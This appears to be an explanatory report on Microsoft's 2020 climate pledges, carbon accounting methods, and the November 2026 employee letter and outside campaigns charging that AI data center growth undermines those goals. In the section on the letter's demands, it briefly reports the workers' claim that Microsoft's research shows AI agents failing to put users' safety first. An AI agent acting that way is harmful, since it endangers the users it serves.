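# Microsoft's climate pledges and its AI data centers: the charge in the November 2026 employee letter

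## The 2020 pledge and how a company counts its carbon

In November 2026, a group of "concerned Microsoft workers" signed an open letter accusing the company of trading its environmental promises for artificial intelligence (AI) and asking it to recommit to them. In July, the company's leaders had said in Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* that AI's growth called for new methods and that they were not lowering their ambition.

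### The announcement of January 2020

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2020), announced the pledges in a blog post, *Microsoft will be carbon negative by 2030*. By 2030, the company would be carbon negative, meaning it would remove more greenhouse gas from the air in a year than it and its value chain emit. By 2050, it would also remove as much carbon as it had emitted since its founding in 1975, counting its direct emissions and those from the electricity it used.

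The 2030 target covers emissions from the factories that make Microsoft's servers, the companies that build its data centers and the electricity that customers' Xboxes use. The 2050 target excludes all of these sources, so it leaves out decades of suppliers' emissions.

Microsoft had called itself carbon neutral since 2012. It based the claim mainly on buying offsets that avoid emissions, and Smith gave the example of paying a landowner not to cut down trees. Such a payment may prevent some harm, but it doesn't remove carbon from the air. Smith uses "net zero" to mean removing as much carbon as a company emits, and "carbon negative" to mean removing more. Microsoft stopped reporting on carbon neutrality in February 2025, when it stopped buying some of the credits and certificates behind the claim.

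In Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) the company sets out the 2030 plan in three parts:

- It will cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions, those from its own fuel and equipment and from the electricity and heat it buys, to near zero.
- It will cut Scope 3 emissions, those of its suppliers, construction, travel and sold products, by more than half from their 2020 level. That level was 12.3 million tonnes, so the target lies below about 6.2 million.
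- It will remove whatever remains.

Smith promised near-zero Scope 1 and 2 emissions "by the middle of this decade", but the fact sheet sets no deadline earlier than 2030 for that cut. It gives a 2025 deadline only for one of the means, a switch to 100% "direct" renewable electricity.

Smith also promised a $1 billion Climate Innovation Fund, to be spent over four years on technologies that cut and remove carbon. By the 2026 report, Microsoft had allocated $815 million of it to 67 recipients.

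Microsoft made three related pledges the same year. It aims to be "water positive" by 2030, which includes returning more water to watersheds than it withdraws. It tightened that measure in fiscal 2025 (the year to 30 June 2025), having previously compared the water it returned with the water it consumed. Consumption leaves out water that a site takes in and then discharges. The company also aims to be "zero waste" by 2030, though its target for waste from operations is to keep 90% of it out of landfills and incinerators. The third pledge was to protect more land than it uses by 2025.

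### The internal carbon fee

Since 2012 Microsoft has charged its own divisions for their emissions. The divisions actually pay this fee, whereas some companies use only a shadow price, which they calculate but never collect. Microsoft spends the money on sustainability projects. In 2019 it raised the fee to $15 a tonne, almost double the previous rate, according to Trellis, a news outlet on corporate sustainability. When Smith made the 2020 announcement, the $15 fee applied to Scope 1, Scope 2 and business travel. He promised to extend the fee to all of Scope 3 from July 2020, starting at a lower rate and raising it until the fee was the same for every tonne.

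Microsoft still appears to charge the fee, though most of it has not risen as the company later said it would. Microsoft (2022) announced a rate of $100 a tonne for business travel, to help pay for sustainable aviation fuel, and promised to keep raising the fee "at an accelerated rate" through fiscal 2030. Trellis' *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees* puts Microsoft's rates at $100 on travel and $15 on everything else, based on a survey of more than 220 companies' sustainability reports for 2024 and 2025.

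If those rates are right, the Scope 3 rate has caught up from its lower start, as Microsoft promised in 2020. But the electricity rate would be the same as in 2019, which is harder to reconcile with the 2022 promise. Net Zero Climate's *Guidelines for setting a net zero aligned internal carbon price* (2025) describes the fee as "progressively escalating", which fits the charge on travel and the phasing-in of Scope 3 better than the rest.

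At $15 a tonne, the fee would raise roughly $300 million on the 20 million or so tonnes Microsoft reported for fiscal 2025. That is about a tenth of 1% of that year's revenue of $282 billion. It would pay for efficiency projects and some carbon removal, but the fee seems unlikely to decide whether a division asks for another data center.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is an outside body that sets standards for corporate climate targets. According to Trellis' *Earning Leadership status with SBTi could cost companies billions*, the top tier under its new standard requires at least $80 a tonne on all of a company's emissions. Microsoft's net-zero commitment with SBTi expired in 2024.

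### The three scopes in one data center

To see how the accounts work, suppose a data center uses 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in a year. That would be modest by Microsoft's standards. In fiscal 2025, the company's data centers in Busan, South Korea, used about twice as much, and those in Boydton, Virginia, about 31 times as much.

Its Scope 1 emissions come from diesel burned in backup generators and refrigerant leaking from cooling equipment. Scope 2 is the carbon dioxide from the power plants that supply its electricity. Scope 3 covers nearly everything else. For a new site, the largest Scope 3 item is likely to be capital goods, which are long-lived purchases such as servers, steel and concrete. Scope 3 also includes emissions from freight, staff commuting, and extracting and transporting the power plants' fuel.

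The operator can meter its electricity use but has to estimate the emissions from manufacturing a server. Microsoft models the materials and design of a sample of its cloud hardware and extends the results to the rest. For other capital goods, it multiplies its spending with each supplier by the emissions per dollar that the supplier reports, and uses industry averages where a supplier reports nothing. Supplier data are used to calculate 78% of the emissions in the category. The Scope 3 figures are therefore less certain than those for Scopes 1 and 2, even though they make up most of the total.

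A company also has to decide where its value chain ends. Microsoft counts the electricity used by its Surface computers and Xbox consoles, but not the electricity used by other manufacturers' computers that run its software. This choice matters because Windows runs on more than a billion active devices. Microsoft applies the same rule every year, so it should not distort the trend.

Microsoft measures its Scope 3 target by its own criteria, which differ from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard rulebook for corporate emissions, in how they treat freight, business travel and sold devices. For freight and business travel, Microsoft subtracts the savings from certificates for cleaner aviation and marine fuel. For devices such as consoles, the Protocol's method counts all the electricity a device will use over its lifetime in the year of sale. Microsoft's criteria instead count the electricity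 used that year by all devices still in use, minus the renewable electricity the company has bought to cover them. For 2020, Scope 3 emissions were 12.3 million tonnes by Microsoft's criteria and 12.5 million by the Protocol's.

### Two ways to count the same electricity

Suppose that the invented data center stands on a grid that emits on average 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Location-based accounting multiplies the site's use by that average:

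100,000 MWh × 0.4 tonnes per MWh = 40,000 tonnes

Nothing the operator signs can change this result directly. It falls only if the site uses less power or the grid becomes cleaner.

Market-based accounting calculates emissions from the operator's contracts. When a wind farm generates a megawatt-hour, it receives a renewable energy certificate, a tradable record of that generation. (Microsoft's documents use the broader term "energy attribute certificate", which includes the European equivalent, the guarantee of origin.) Whoever retires the certificate, so that nobody can use it again, may count one megawatt-hour of consumption as zero-emission. An operator that retires 100,000 certificates therefore reports zero tonnes for 100,000 megawatt-hours of consumption, although the power plants supplying the site have burned the same fuel as before.

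| What the operator buys in addition to grid power | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes |
| Certificates for 60,000 MWh | 40,000 tonnes | 16,000 tonnes |
| Certificates for 100,000 MWh from an old wind farm | 40,000 tonnes | 0 |
| A long-term contract for 100,000 MWh a year from a new wind farm | 40,000 tonnes, or slightly less | 0 |

The last two rows look the same in a market-based account, but much of the dispute over clean electricity is about the difference between them.

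In the third row, the operator buys spot certificates, which are sold separately from the power on a short contract, usually from an existing plant. Microsoft counts a contract as short if it delivers all its certificates within two years. The old wind farm would probably have run anyway. The purchase moves the right to claim its output from one customer to another and gives the owner a little extra income, but it may add no clean power.

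The fourth row is a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output, in this case with its certificates. Developers often sign one before they build, because lenders are more willing to finance a wind farm once a creditworthy customer has agreed to buy its power. If the plant would not have existed without the contract, its power is additional, and the grid's average emissions rate falls a little for everyone. A certificate can't show whether a plant meets that test, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the contract. Microsoft states that its agreements are generally for new projects to which its financial involvement is "critical".

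Microsoft stopped buying spot certificates in February 2025 and left them out of its accounts for all of fiscal 2025, which raised its reported emissions for that year.

A residual factor, the average emissions per megawatt-hour of a grid's unclaimed electricity, prevents some double counting. Without it, wind power claimed by one customer also lowers the grid average that other customers use. Suppose a fifth of the power on the invented grid is renewable and certificate holders have claimed all of it. The other four-fifths produces all the emissions, so the residual factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour. An operator with no certificates would report 50,000 tonnes by market, more than its 40,000 by location. Microsoft applies residual factors to its uncovered electricity in Europe. Elsewhere it generally uses the plain grid average, which can understate its market-based emissions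 where other buyers have already claimed the clean power.

The 2020 pledge depended from the start on how Microsoft counted its emissions. Smith put the company's Scope 2 emissions for that year at about 4 million tonnes, which fits the location-based figure of 4.3 million tonnes in Microsoft's fact sheet. The target of near zero uses the market-based count, which was 0.46 million tonnes in 2020. On that measure, certificates and contracts had already removed nearly nine-tenths of the total before the plan began, so the pledge was largely to hold emissions near zero while the company grew. That could still be demanding, given how fast Microsoft's electricity use has risen, but it is a different promise from eliminating 4 million tonnes.

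### Fiscal years and restated figures

Microsoft names its fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2025 ran from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. Press reports often shorten this to "2025", as Day (2026) does in *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom*. A reader could take that to mean the calendar year, but half of the period fell in 2024, and the figures exclude anything Microsoft built or switched on after June 2025. The figures came out in July 2026 and were the latest available when the workers wrote their letter, 16 months after the fiscal year ended.

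Microsoft also recalculates its figures for past years when it changes a method, corrects an error or buys another company. It has adjusted several categories to account for its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard King in October 2023. This is sound practice, because a baseline that left out part of the present company would make emissions growth look larger than it was. Older articles may therefore give different totals for the same year. For example, Trellis lists 15.5 million tonnes for Microsoft in 2024, while the 2026 fact sheet lists 16.2 million for fiscal 2024.

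The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche reviewed the fiscal 2025 figures and found nothing that called for material changes. The review gave limited assurance, which is substantially less than a full examination gives. It did not cover earlier years, including the 2020 baseline, or progress against the goals.

The targets also follow the fiscal calendar. Microsoft notes in the fact sheet that all target years are fiscal years unless it states otherwise, and it makes an exception for single-use plastics but not for carbon. On that reading, the year in which the company has to be carbon negative runs from 1 July 2029 to 30 June 2030.

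## What the employee letter asks, and the case behind it

### Who wrote the letter and how it came out

The letter became public on 6 November 2026 through a *New York Times* report on buyouts that Microsoft had offered to about 60,000 staff. Three days later, *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026), an article for the games news site Vertical Slice, linked to the letter's text on Palform, an online form service.

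Microsoft had announced the buyouts on 26 October. They were open to staff in the United States, Britain, Canada and India at level 70 or below on the company's grading scale, on the same terms as standard severance (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft buyouts*). The company said it aimed to put "the right talent in the right places" rather than cut headcount. Outside economists largely agreed, according to *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026).

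Sakshi Post's *Microsoft Employees Revolt Against AI* (2026), citing the Times, reports that the letter was circulating inside Microsoft before the buyout announcement. The buyouts therefore probably didn't prompt the letter, though they help to explain the attention it received.

The signers call themselves "concerned Microsoft workers" and address their colleagues and the company's leaders. In *Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising*, Kanchwala describes them as current and former employees. The group is open to full-time staff, people at subsidiaries such as GitHub and LinkedIn, vendors, interns and contractors.

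The number of signers does not appear to be public. It could be a few dozen or several thousand, out of a workforce of more than 200,000. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what Microsoft's staff think in general, and its case depends on the strength of its arguments.

### What the workers demand

Most of the letter is about working conditions. The workers describe life at Microsoft as "joyless and demoralizing" and say the decline began when the company stepped up its investment in AI. They complain of heavy workloads, repeated reorganizations and the risk that AI will replace them. By Kanchwala's account, they feel pushed to use AI tools for nearly all their work, and speed is the only reason they are given. Many get little training, and they lose time correcting bad output and withdrawing features that work poorly. Kerr quotes them calling the policy "speed-at-all-costs".

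They also claim that Microsoft's own research shows AI agents failing to put users' safety first, and that internal planning documents discuss how to get people hooked on AI products. They object to the company's contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Israeli military, to "circular" investments among a small group of AI firms, and to secretive data center projects.

The demands come under three headings: no AI without "worker input and protections", no AI without protections for communities, and "no trading away environmental promises for AI". Under the third, the workers want Microsoft to recommit to being carbon negative, water positive and zero waste by 2030.

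These are three of the pledges Microsoft made in 2020. Neither Kanchwala nor Sakshi Post mentions the 2050 promise on historical emissions or the pledge on land. Neither reports a demand for interim targets, a limit on new data centers or a particular source of power.

Recommitting to the three goals would require very little of Microsoft, which still publishes them and could simply repeat them. The ban on "trading away" goes further, because it implies that when a goal and an AI project conflict, Microsoft would sometimes have to build later, build elsewhere or pay more for clean power. In their complaints about both the climate and their jobs, the workers object to managers treating the speed of AI as a reason that overrides everything else.

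### Staff pressure since 2019

Microsoft employees criticized the company's climate record before it had a carbon-negative goal. In September 2019, employees posted a letter on GitHub, the company's code-sharing site, saying they could no longer ignore "Microsoft's complicity in the climate crisis". According to Windows Central's *Microsoft employees call company 'complicit' in climate crisis in joint letter* (2019), the letter appeared a few days before the Global Climate Strike of 20 September and soon after Microsoft announced a partnership with the oil company Chevron and the oilfield services company Schlumberger.

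They objected to Microsoft selling cloud computing and AI to oil companies, which use them to find oil and extract it more cheaply. Burning that oil adds carbon dioxide to the air. Smith announced the carbon-negative pledge four months later, but the accounts behind it don't include emissions from oil that customers extract with the help of Microsoft's software. Microsoft could therefore meet its 2030 goal in full without addressing the 2019 complaint.

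Holly Alpine worked at Microsoft for a decade and helped set up the Sustainability Connected Community, an employee group. She spent years urging the company's leaders to cancel its oil and gas contracts, then resigned in 2024 to start the Enabled Emissions Campaign, as Roberts (2026) recounts in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*. "Enabled emissions" are those that a supplier's product makes possible but that appear in the accounts of its customers, or of their customers. Microsoft told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that it was in regular contact with employee groups, and argued that technology can help the oil industry decarbonize.

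Alpine, the Purdue University economist Maksym Chepeliev and their co-authors have since tried to estimate the size of the effect in a paper in *npj Climate Action*. In their model, AI that makes both fossil fuels and renewables more productive raises global emissions by as much as 1.8 billion tonnes a year. That upper figure is about 90 times the emissions Microsoft reported for fiscal 2025, but it covers AI across the global energy industry, so Microsoft's share would be much smaller.

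Roberts put two objections to them. The model may undercount what AI does for renewables, and a competitor might take Microsoft's oil contracts if Microsoft gave them up. The second objection affects how much oil Microsoft could keep in the ground by withdrawing. It is weaker against the charge of complicity, because a company can share responsibility for work that another company would otherwise have done.

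Bloomberg reported on 28 August 2026 that internal documents showed many Microsoft employees questioning the data centers' energy and water use, carbon emissions and effect on nearby communities. Noelle Walsh, a senior executive, responded in an internal message, conceding that AI's rapid growth had made the company's promised emissions cuts harder to deliver. Sina's *微软试图安抚内部员工* (2026) ("Microsoft tries to reassure its own staff") relays Bloomberg's story in Chinese.

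The November letter had a recent history inside Microsoft, and other staff shared its signers' doubts. When employees protested in 2019, Microsoft had not yet made its climate pledges, and they objected to what customers did with its products. By 2026, workers could hold the company to its own targets, which is an easier case to make because Microsoft had already accepted the standard.

In November 2025, a year before the Microsoft letter, more than 1,000 Amazon workers signed an open letter against what they saw as a rush to build AI regardless of the consequences. Like the Microsoft workers, they asked for clean power for data centers and a say in how their company uses AI. Both groups combined concerns about the climate, jobs and the military or policing uses of AI. The Amazon workers had a public count of signatures and an established organization, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice,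 which grew out of protests in 2019. They asked for a stricter standard on electricity than Amazon had set, while the Microsoft workers mainly want their employer to keep its existing pledges. Amazon aims for net-zero emissions by 2040, ten years after Microsoft's target date. The Amazon group also signed a letter to Microsoft from outside the company in May 2026.

### The case that outsiders make

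That letter came from Stand.earth, an environmental campaign group, and it includes much of the detail missing from accounts of the workers' letter. More than 50 organizations signed it, including the Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA, Public Citizen and Friends of the Earth U.S. Stand.earth's *Microsoft’s faltering commitment to decarbonization goals prompts criticism in open letter* (2026) describes the letter as a response to news that Microsoft was discussing whether to abandon its hourly goal. Under that goal, by 2030 Microsoft would cover its electricity use in every hour with carbon-free power generated in that same hour.

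The signers concede that Microsoft "used to be a leader" in clean energy and climate targets. In the text that NAVA Advocacy reproduces, they warn that the company may now "abandon" its "pledge to the planet" to build data centers as fast as possible, whatever the consequences. They ask it to recommit to clean energy, community health, affordability and environmental responsibility. They also repeat the 2019 complaint that Microsoft sells AI and cloud services that help oil and gas companies increase production.

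Much of this was a warning about a decision Microsoft had not yet announced. Stand.earth had stronger evidence in the company's power projects. By its calculations, three planned gas-fired projects would increase the carbon footprint of Microsoft's data centers by 160%. Its campaigner Rachel Kitchin accused the company of wanting "to have its cake and eat it too" by building gas plants while claiming to be 100% renewable.

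The claim Kitchin attacks is based on annual matching, in which a company buys as much renewable electricity over a year as it uses, regardless of when or where that electricity is generated. A data center can run on gas through a windless night while certificates from a distant solar farm cancel its emissions on paper. Stand.earth considers annual matching insufficient and potentially misleading. It also contrasts the gas projects with Smith's comments to the Associated Press in March 2026, when he said he was confident that Microsoft was on track for its 2030 carbon goal.

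A separate petition, Stand.earth's *Tell Microsoft to act like a climate leader*, asks the company to run its data centers at all hours on local, additional renewable power. It doesn't ask Microsoft to stop building. The same rules would apply to colocation sites, where Microsoft rents space in somebody else's building. Otherwise, the company could meet a strict standard at the sites it owns and lease the rest from landlords who burn gas.

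Some of the signers' complaints are local. Microsoft plans a 1,350-acre site in Person County, North Carolina, where coal ash has already contaminated groundwater and the whole county was in extreme drought in May. Steph Gans, of Clean Water for North Carolina, recalled Microsoft's promises about water and asked why the community should believe them. Her question concerns the "water positive" pledge, which the workers also want Microsoft to renew. The global total of water Microsoft returns to watersheds may mean little to residents if that water goes to a river somewhere else.

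By late summer, the campaign had grown to 157 organizations and 52,257 individuals, according to Stand.earth's *Microsoft, Your Data Center Buildout Ran Into a Problem*. The campaigners now also address investors, arguing that public hostility makes the building program a bad risk. They cite a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed more data centers, and a count of 75 projects, worth a combined $130 billion, that were disrupted in the first three months of 2026. Both figures cover the whole industry. They may worry shareholders, but they don't show whether Microsoft has kept its climate promises.

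Customers have a more direct interest. When a business rents computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, some of the emissions from making and running the servers count as that business's Scope 3 emissions. A rise in Microsoft's emissions can therefore make it harder for customers to meet their own targets, and they can't tell which of their choices would help if Microsoft reports only averages.

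ClimateAction.Tech, a network of technology workers concerned about the climate, is collecting signatures from such customers until 31 December 2026 and plans to deliver their letter in the first week of January. The letter, ClimateAction.Tech's *Open Letter To Microsoft* (2026), cites Microsoft's own figures: total emissions are 57% above the 2020 baseline, energy use is up 168%, and Scope 3 makes up about 97% of the footprint. It dates the 57% to 2026, though the latest accounts end in June 2025. The signers acknowledge that Scope 1 and 2 emissions have fallen by around 30%.

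They want a written response within 60 days and a meeting with the responsible executives. Their requests are much more specific than those reported from the workers' letter:

- Microsoft should restate its carbon, water and waste goals as absolute reductions, with dated milestones on the way, and put cuts ahead of credits and removals.
- It should report the energy, water and carbon cost of its AI services in units a customer can use, such as per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). It should separate the training of models from their everyday use and break the figures down by region.
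- It should publish energy and water use for each site, and the emissions from building data centers and making their hardware.
- It should match its electricity by the hour in each region, and disclose whether new demand brings clean generation or new fossil capacity onto the grid.
- It should start no new gas projects.

The request for milestones is probably the most useful of these. Microsoft's Scope 3 target is already absolute, but a goal with a single date can't be missed until that date, when it is too late to do much about it. Annual milestones would let customers and staff see earlier whether the company was on course.

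The signers also hint that they may take their business elsewhere, but that threat looks weak so far. By early November, the letter had 33 signatures, from 15 individuals and 18 organizations, and most of the organizations appear to be small consultancies, digital agencies and sustainability firms. The count was only a week old, and the threat would be stronger if a few large buyers signed.

These critics start from different grievances, but their claims fit together into one argument:

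1. Microsoft set its carbon goal as a total for the whole company and its suppliers, so growth doesn't loosen it.
2. The pace of building for AI is the company's own choice. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club argues that technology can advance without giving up the climate progress already made.
3. Where clean power would mean waiting, Microsoft has chosen not to wait. ClimateAction.Tech attributes the turn to gas turbines to the delays in getting a grid connection.
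4. Annual matching lets the company go on describing its electricity as renewable while this happens.

If all four claims hold, the climate goals have not restrained the part of the business that drives Microsoft's emissions. That would be true even if Microsoft made its 2020 pledges in good faith, before it knew how much computing AI would need. The argument depends most on the second and third claims. A defender could accept that emissions rose and still deny that Microsoft had much choice, if building more slowly would only have sent customers to rivals with dirtier power. The critics would need to show that Microsoft had cleaner options at the time and didn't take them.

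### Three readings of the charge

"Trading away" a promise can mean several things, and people who make the accusation against Microsoft don't always mean the same one.

The charge is wrong if it means that Microsoft dropped the three goals the workers name. Microsoft still lists carbon negative, water positive and zero waste on its website, each with the date 2030, and describes them as commitments that "continue to guide our approach". *Microsoft's AI drive saw its carbon emissions grow by 25 percent* (Moon, 2026) comes close to this reading by describing the AI push as having "wrecked" the 2030 goal, but a company can be far from a goal without having given it up. The reading is more plausible for the hourly electricity goal, a separate promise that executives had considered shelving, according to Sina.

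**Microsoft kept the goals in name only.** A company can leave a target on its website long after it has stopped planning to meet it. Rising emissions are some evidence of this, but Microsoft could still be counting on clean-power contracts now in preparation and carbon removal to bring emissions down steeply late in the decade. Its plans and spending would be better evidence. Sina also relays that Microsoft told its sustainability partners to expect fewer new deals for carbon credits. That would be odd for a company that needs to remove whatever emissions it can't cut, unless it had already bought enough credits or found another way.

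Alpine holds a broader version of this view. In remarks to the newsletter Heated, which reddmonitor reproduces in *Microsoft won't save the planet*, she argued that "you don't get to call yourself the company of climate action" while being the fossil fuel industry's largest cloud provider. Her objection to the name would stand even if she accepted every figure in Microsoft's accounts, because the accounts leave out the oil.

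**Microsoft set aside its climate goals whenever they slowed AI.** This reading is the closest to the workers' own heading, and under it Microsoft may still be sincere. The company could sign contracts for wind farms, design more efficient servers and pay for carbon removal, and the charge would still be true if it did these things only where they didn't delay the AI business.

Testing the charge requires looking at cases where a climate goal conflicted with an AI project. The gas plants are the critics' best example, and the talks about the hourly goal are another. A site that Microsoft delayed, moved or turned down because of its emissions would be evidence against the charge. The critics name no such site, but companies seldom announce the projects they reject, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. Because the charge is that the goals gave way "whenever" there was a conflict,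 a single clear exception would refute it. A few exceptions would not refute the weaker claim that the goals usually gave way, which would still be serious.

In the foreword to Microsoft's July report, *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), the company's leaders wrote that "the context has evolved, and so must our approach". Microsoft will have sacrificed nothing if the new approach reaches the same goals by other means, but the workers would have a case if it turned out to mean lower standards for the projects Microsoft most wants to finish quickly.

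## How Microsoft answers the criticism

Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter's climate demand. Kanchwala and Sakshi Post reported no response when they covered the letter on 9 November, and none was known by early December.

Chief executive Satya Nadella has since talked about the buyouts. In *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*, Arshad (2026) quotes him as saying that not every part of Microsoft has "got the memo" on AI, and that employees who feel stuck in their teams are free to leave. These remarks largely confirm the letter's complaint about pressure to use AI, but they don't address the climate goals.

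The company's case on climate therefore has to come from what its leaders said before November, in annual reports, interviews and Noelle Walsh's August message to staff. Campaigners and employees were already making much the same criticism, so it is fair to compare the leaders' answers with the letter.

### How the message changed from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Smith said that AI had moved the carbon goal further away than it was when Microsoft set it, but the company did not change the goal. He and Melanie Nakagawa, the chief sustainability officer, began their foreword to Microsoft's *2024 Environmental Sustainability Report* by restating the 2020 pledges and their date of 2030.

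Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) took a more patient tone. The company remained "resolute in our commitment" to the climate goals, but it now called the work a "marathon, not a sprint". Patience makes sense for reactors and steel plants, which take years to build, but less so for data centers, because one that opens in 2026 will very probably still be drawing power in the target year.

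In the foreword to Microsoft's July 2026 report, Smith and Nakagawa gave a different explanation for the difficulty: "sustainability solutions are not scaling fast enough to meet demand". They promised to refine the company's strategies as conditions change, and added, "It does not mean we are lowering our ambition."

The foreword leaves out the year 2030, but the date appears a few pages later beside each of the three goals, so the omission may be only a matter of drafting. Nakagawa also defended the date in person that month. *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions* (Uko, 2026) reports that she maintained the target was still feasible. In an interview with Trellis, partly reposted in Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* (2026), she said the report was "a candid take" on where progress was proving difficult.

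The 2024 and 2026 explanations are compatible. AI raised the demand for clean power and materials, and the supply did not keep up. That shortage explains why building fast causes high emissions, but not why Microsoft had to build so fast.

### "Growth was expected"

Smith and Nakagawa wrote of the 25% rise in emissions in fiscal 2025 that "growth-related emissions pressure was expected". They thought it mattered more where the pressure was concentrated, and pointed to the growing share that comes from electricity.

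Microsoft can reasonably point out that its 2020 pledge set a target for one year at the end of the decade and did not promise that emissions would fall every year until then. If a data center opens before the wind farm meant to supply it, emissions rise first and fall later. By the 2026 report, Microsoft had agreements for up to 40 gigawatts of new renewable power, of which 19 gigawatts were running.

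The argument is harder to reconcile with what Smith said two years earlier. Microsoft needed a bigger plan than the one it made in 2020 if AI took it by surprise, and should have allowed for the growth in that plan if it saw it coming. Most likely, nobody at Microsoft foresaw the AI boom in 2020, but by 2024 the company could predict the next year's emissions fairly well because it had already ordered the buildings. In that case, the rise in emissions was a known consequence of a company decision, which is close to what the workers allege, though it doesn't establish that Microsoft had a cleaner way to meet the same demand.

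Google and Amazon also reported higher emissions that summer, with rises of 18% and 16%, according to Changemakr Asia, although Amazon's total includes its delivery business. Microsoft's rise was the largest of the three, partly because it had stopped buying spot certificates. The comparison suggests that any company building for AI at this speed would have struggled. It is less useful as an excuse, because Microsoft had set itself a harder goal than Amazon, with an earlier deadline.

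### Revenue and efficiency

Microsoft also argued in 2025 that its emissions had grown more slowly than its revenue. Over five years this is still true. Revenue went from $143 billion in fiscal 2020 to $282 billion in fiscal 2025, a rise of 97%, while emissions rose 57%. Emissions per dollar of revenue therefore fell by about a fifth:

1.57 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 0.80

In the latest year the relationship reversed, with revenue up 15% and emissions up 25%. The end of spot certificates accounts for part of the reversal, and a single year is limited evidence. But electricity use, which certificates don't affect, also grew faster than revenue, rising 24% to 37 million megawatt-hours. In Microsoft's defense, a new data center causes emissions during construction and earns its revenue over the years that follow, so a building boom makes the ratio of emissions to revenue look worse than it may turn out to be.

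The pledge is about total emissions, so none of this bears directly on it. A company can halve its emissions per dollar of sales and still emit more each year if its sales more than double. The ratio is evidence that Microsoft has become less carbon-intensive, which its critics could accept without weakening their argument.

Walsh's reply to staff in August also relied on ratios. She conceded that AI had made the promised cuts harder to deliver. According to Sina, she then said that the company's data centers use water almost 90% more efficiently than its first generation did, and that more than 90% of retired hardware is reused or recycled. She also cited the 40 gigawatts of renewable agreements and argued that communities should share in the gains from AI infrastructure without bearing its burdens.

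How far can efficiency go? The standard measure for a data center is power usage effectiveness, the total energy a site uses divided by the energy that reaches its servers and network equipment. Microsoft averaged 1.17 in fiscal 2025. For every unit of energy used in computing, in other words, the sites used another 0.17 on cooling, power distribution and the like. If engineers could eliminate that overhead completely, total use would fall by

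0.17 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 15%

which is less than the growth of a single year. Any larger savings have to come from the servers, chips and software. Microsoft has put nearly 4 million idle servers into low-power states. It has also found more than 690 megawatts of unused capacity in existing data centers, about as much as a mid-sized power station supplies, so it could run more work without adding buildings. This probably saved a good deal of concrete and steel. It would not reduce electricity use, since the point was to put the spare capacity to work.

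### The chart of avoided emissions

Smith and Nakagawa's main evidence in July was a chart comparing Microsoft's reported emissions with a model of what they might have been without four measures: purchases of carbon-free electricity, sustainable fuels, more efficient Xbox consoles and lower-carbon Surface computers. Reported emissions rose from about 13 million tonnes in fiscal 2020 to 20 million in fiscal 2025, while the modeled emissions reached 34 million. Microsoft therefore estimates that the measures avoided 14 million tonnes in fiscal 2025.

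Electricity probably accounts for most of the gap. The invented grid used earlier emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so 37 million megawatt-hours would produce about 15 million tonnes. Microsoft reports roughly 2.6 million tonnes for Scope 2, so its clean-power purchases could account for about 12 million tonnes of the difference. The chart therefore mostly shows the difference between location-based and market-based accounting, and its value depends on how much of the purchased power is additional.

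The lines were also about 3 million tonnes apart in fiscal 2020. Microsoft was buying renewable power before it made the pledge, so some of the emissions avoided in fiscal 2025 would presumably have been avoided without the pledge.

The larger difficulty is what the model holds fixed. Both lines include every data center Microsoft built for AI, so the gap between them measures how much the four interventions achieved given that growth. It can't show whether the growth was compatible with the pledge. Suppose Microsoft had been twice as large in fiscal 2025, with twice the data centers, and had applied the same measures in the same proportions:

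| | Modeled, without the measures | Reported | "Avoided" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chart for fiscal 2025 | 34 million tonnes | 20 million | 14 million |
| The same company at twice the size | 68 million | 40 million | 28 million |

The second company has avoided twice as much and is much further from its goal. Testing the workers' charge requires a different comparison, such as the same four measures with a slower building program, or reported emissions against the path to 2030. Under Microsoft's plan, emissions have to fall to roughly 6 million tonnes before carbon removal covers the rest.

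In a footnote, Microsoft describes the chart's estimate as "directional in nature" and warns readers not to take it as a comprehensive measure of reductions. Within those limits, the chart is evidence against one accusation, that the company has done nothing that matters. If the power contracts are even half as effective as modeled, emissions would have been millions of tonnes higher without them.

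### Building markets for clean technology

Microsoft's case is stronger on effects that its own carbon accounts don't include. Green steel and low-carbon concrete are expensive partly because few factories make them, and investors hesitate to fund factories without customers. A large buyer that commits early can persuade investors to fund them, and later buyers then pay less.

The clearest example is an agreement with Stegra, which is building a large plant in northern Sweden to make steel with up to 95% lower emissions. Microsoft expects to get steel and the associated certificates from Stegra over seven years. In 2025 Microsoft finished field tests of two concrete mixes that replace some of the cement with slag or recycled glass. It has also tried framing data centers partly in timber, which cut the carbon in the structure by up to 35%.

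These measures are worthwhile, and most are at an early stage. Microsoft plans to pilot the concrete in "select" projects, which implies that it is building most of its current data centers with something closer to ordinary concrete. Its design target for each project is a 30% cut in embodied carbon, meaning the emissions from making the materials and constructing the building. If it met that target everywhere while building twice as many data centers of the same size, total embodied emissions would still rise by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4).

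Microsoft makes investments of this kind mainly through its Climate Innovation Fund. The fund has allocated $815 million since 2020, only about 0.7% of the $115.9 billion that Arshad reports Microsoft spent on equipment in fiscal 2026 alone.

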